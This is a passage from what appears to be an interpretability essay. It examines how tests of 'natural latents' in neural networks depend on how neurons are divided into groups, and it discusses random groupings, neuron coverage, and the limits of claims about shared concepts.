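Wentworth replies that the physical world has a preferred division into parts. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat separate regions of space as the parts, but not to use variables that mix the states of five distant regions. This argument is convincing for gases and fairly convincing for images, but it has limits even in the physical world. A commenter imagined a machine designed atom by atom, in which the position of one arm is consistent with either mining or travelling. The machine is certainly doing one or the other, but it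 may be impossible to tell which from any small part of it.

The reply is weaker inside a network, because neurons in a fully connected layer have no location. If we swap two of them along with their weights, the network computes the same function. Dividing a system by attention heads, token positions or separately trained networks is still less arbitrary, because these units exist before anyone looks for a latent.

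Another option is to make the result depend less on which groups are chosen. Doimo and colleagues drew their groups at random, so their finding holds for typical groups. A test of natural latents could do the same by fixing several hundred random divisions in advance and reporting the spread of the errors. It could also report the smallest group of neurons that the latent can be read from. This follows a suggestion, made in a discussion of the theory, to rate a latent by how many different subsets determine it and how small they are.

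The groups should together cover the whole layer. Ehrlich and colleagues found that analysing five randomly chosen neurons does not bound their measure for the full layer, because information that seems to need two of the five may be available from a single neuron outside them. When they merged all ten neurons of a layer into five pairs, they proved that the true value lay between the measured value and twice the measured value.

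The dependence on observables is also partly intended, because the theorem guarantees a shared concept only for agents who make the same predictions about the same variables. A latent that is natural over neurons supports a claim about how the network stores information, but not that the network shares a concept with a person, regardless of how a researcher divides the neurons.
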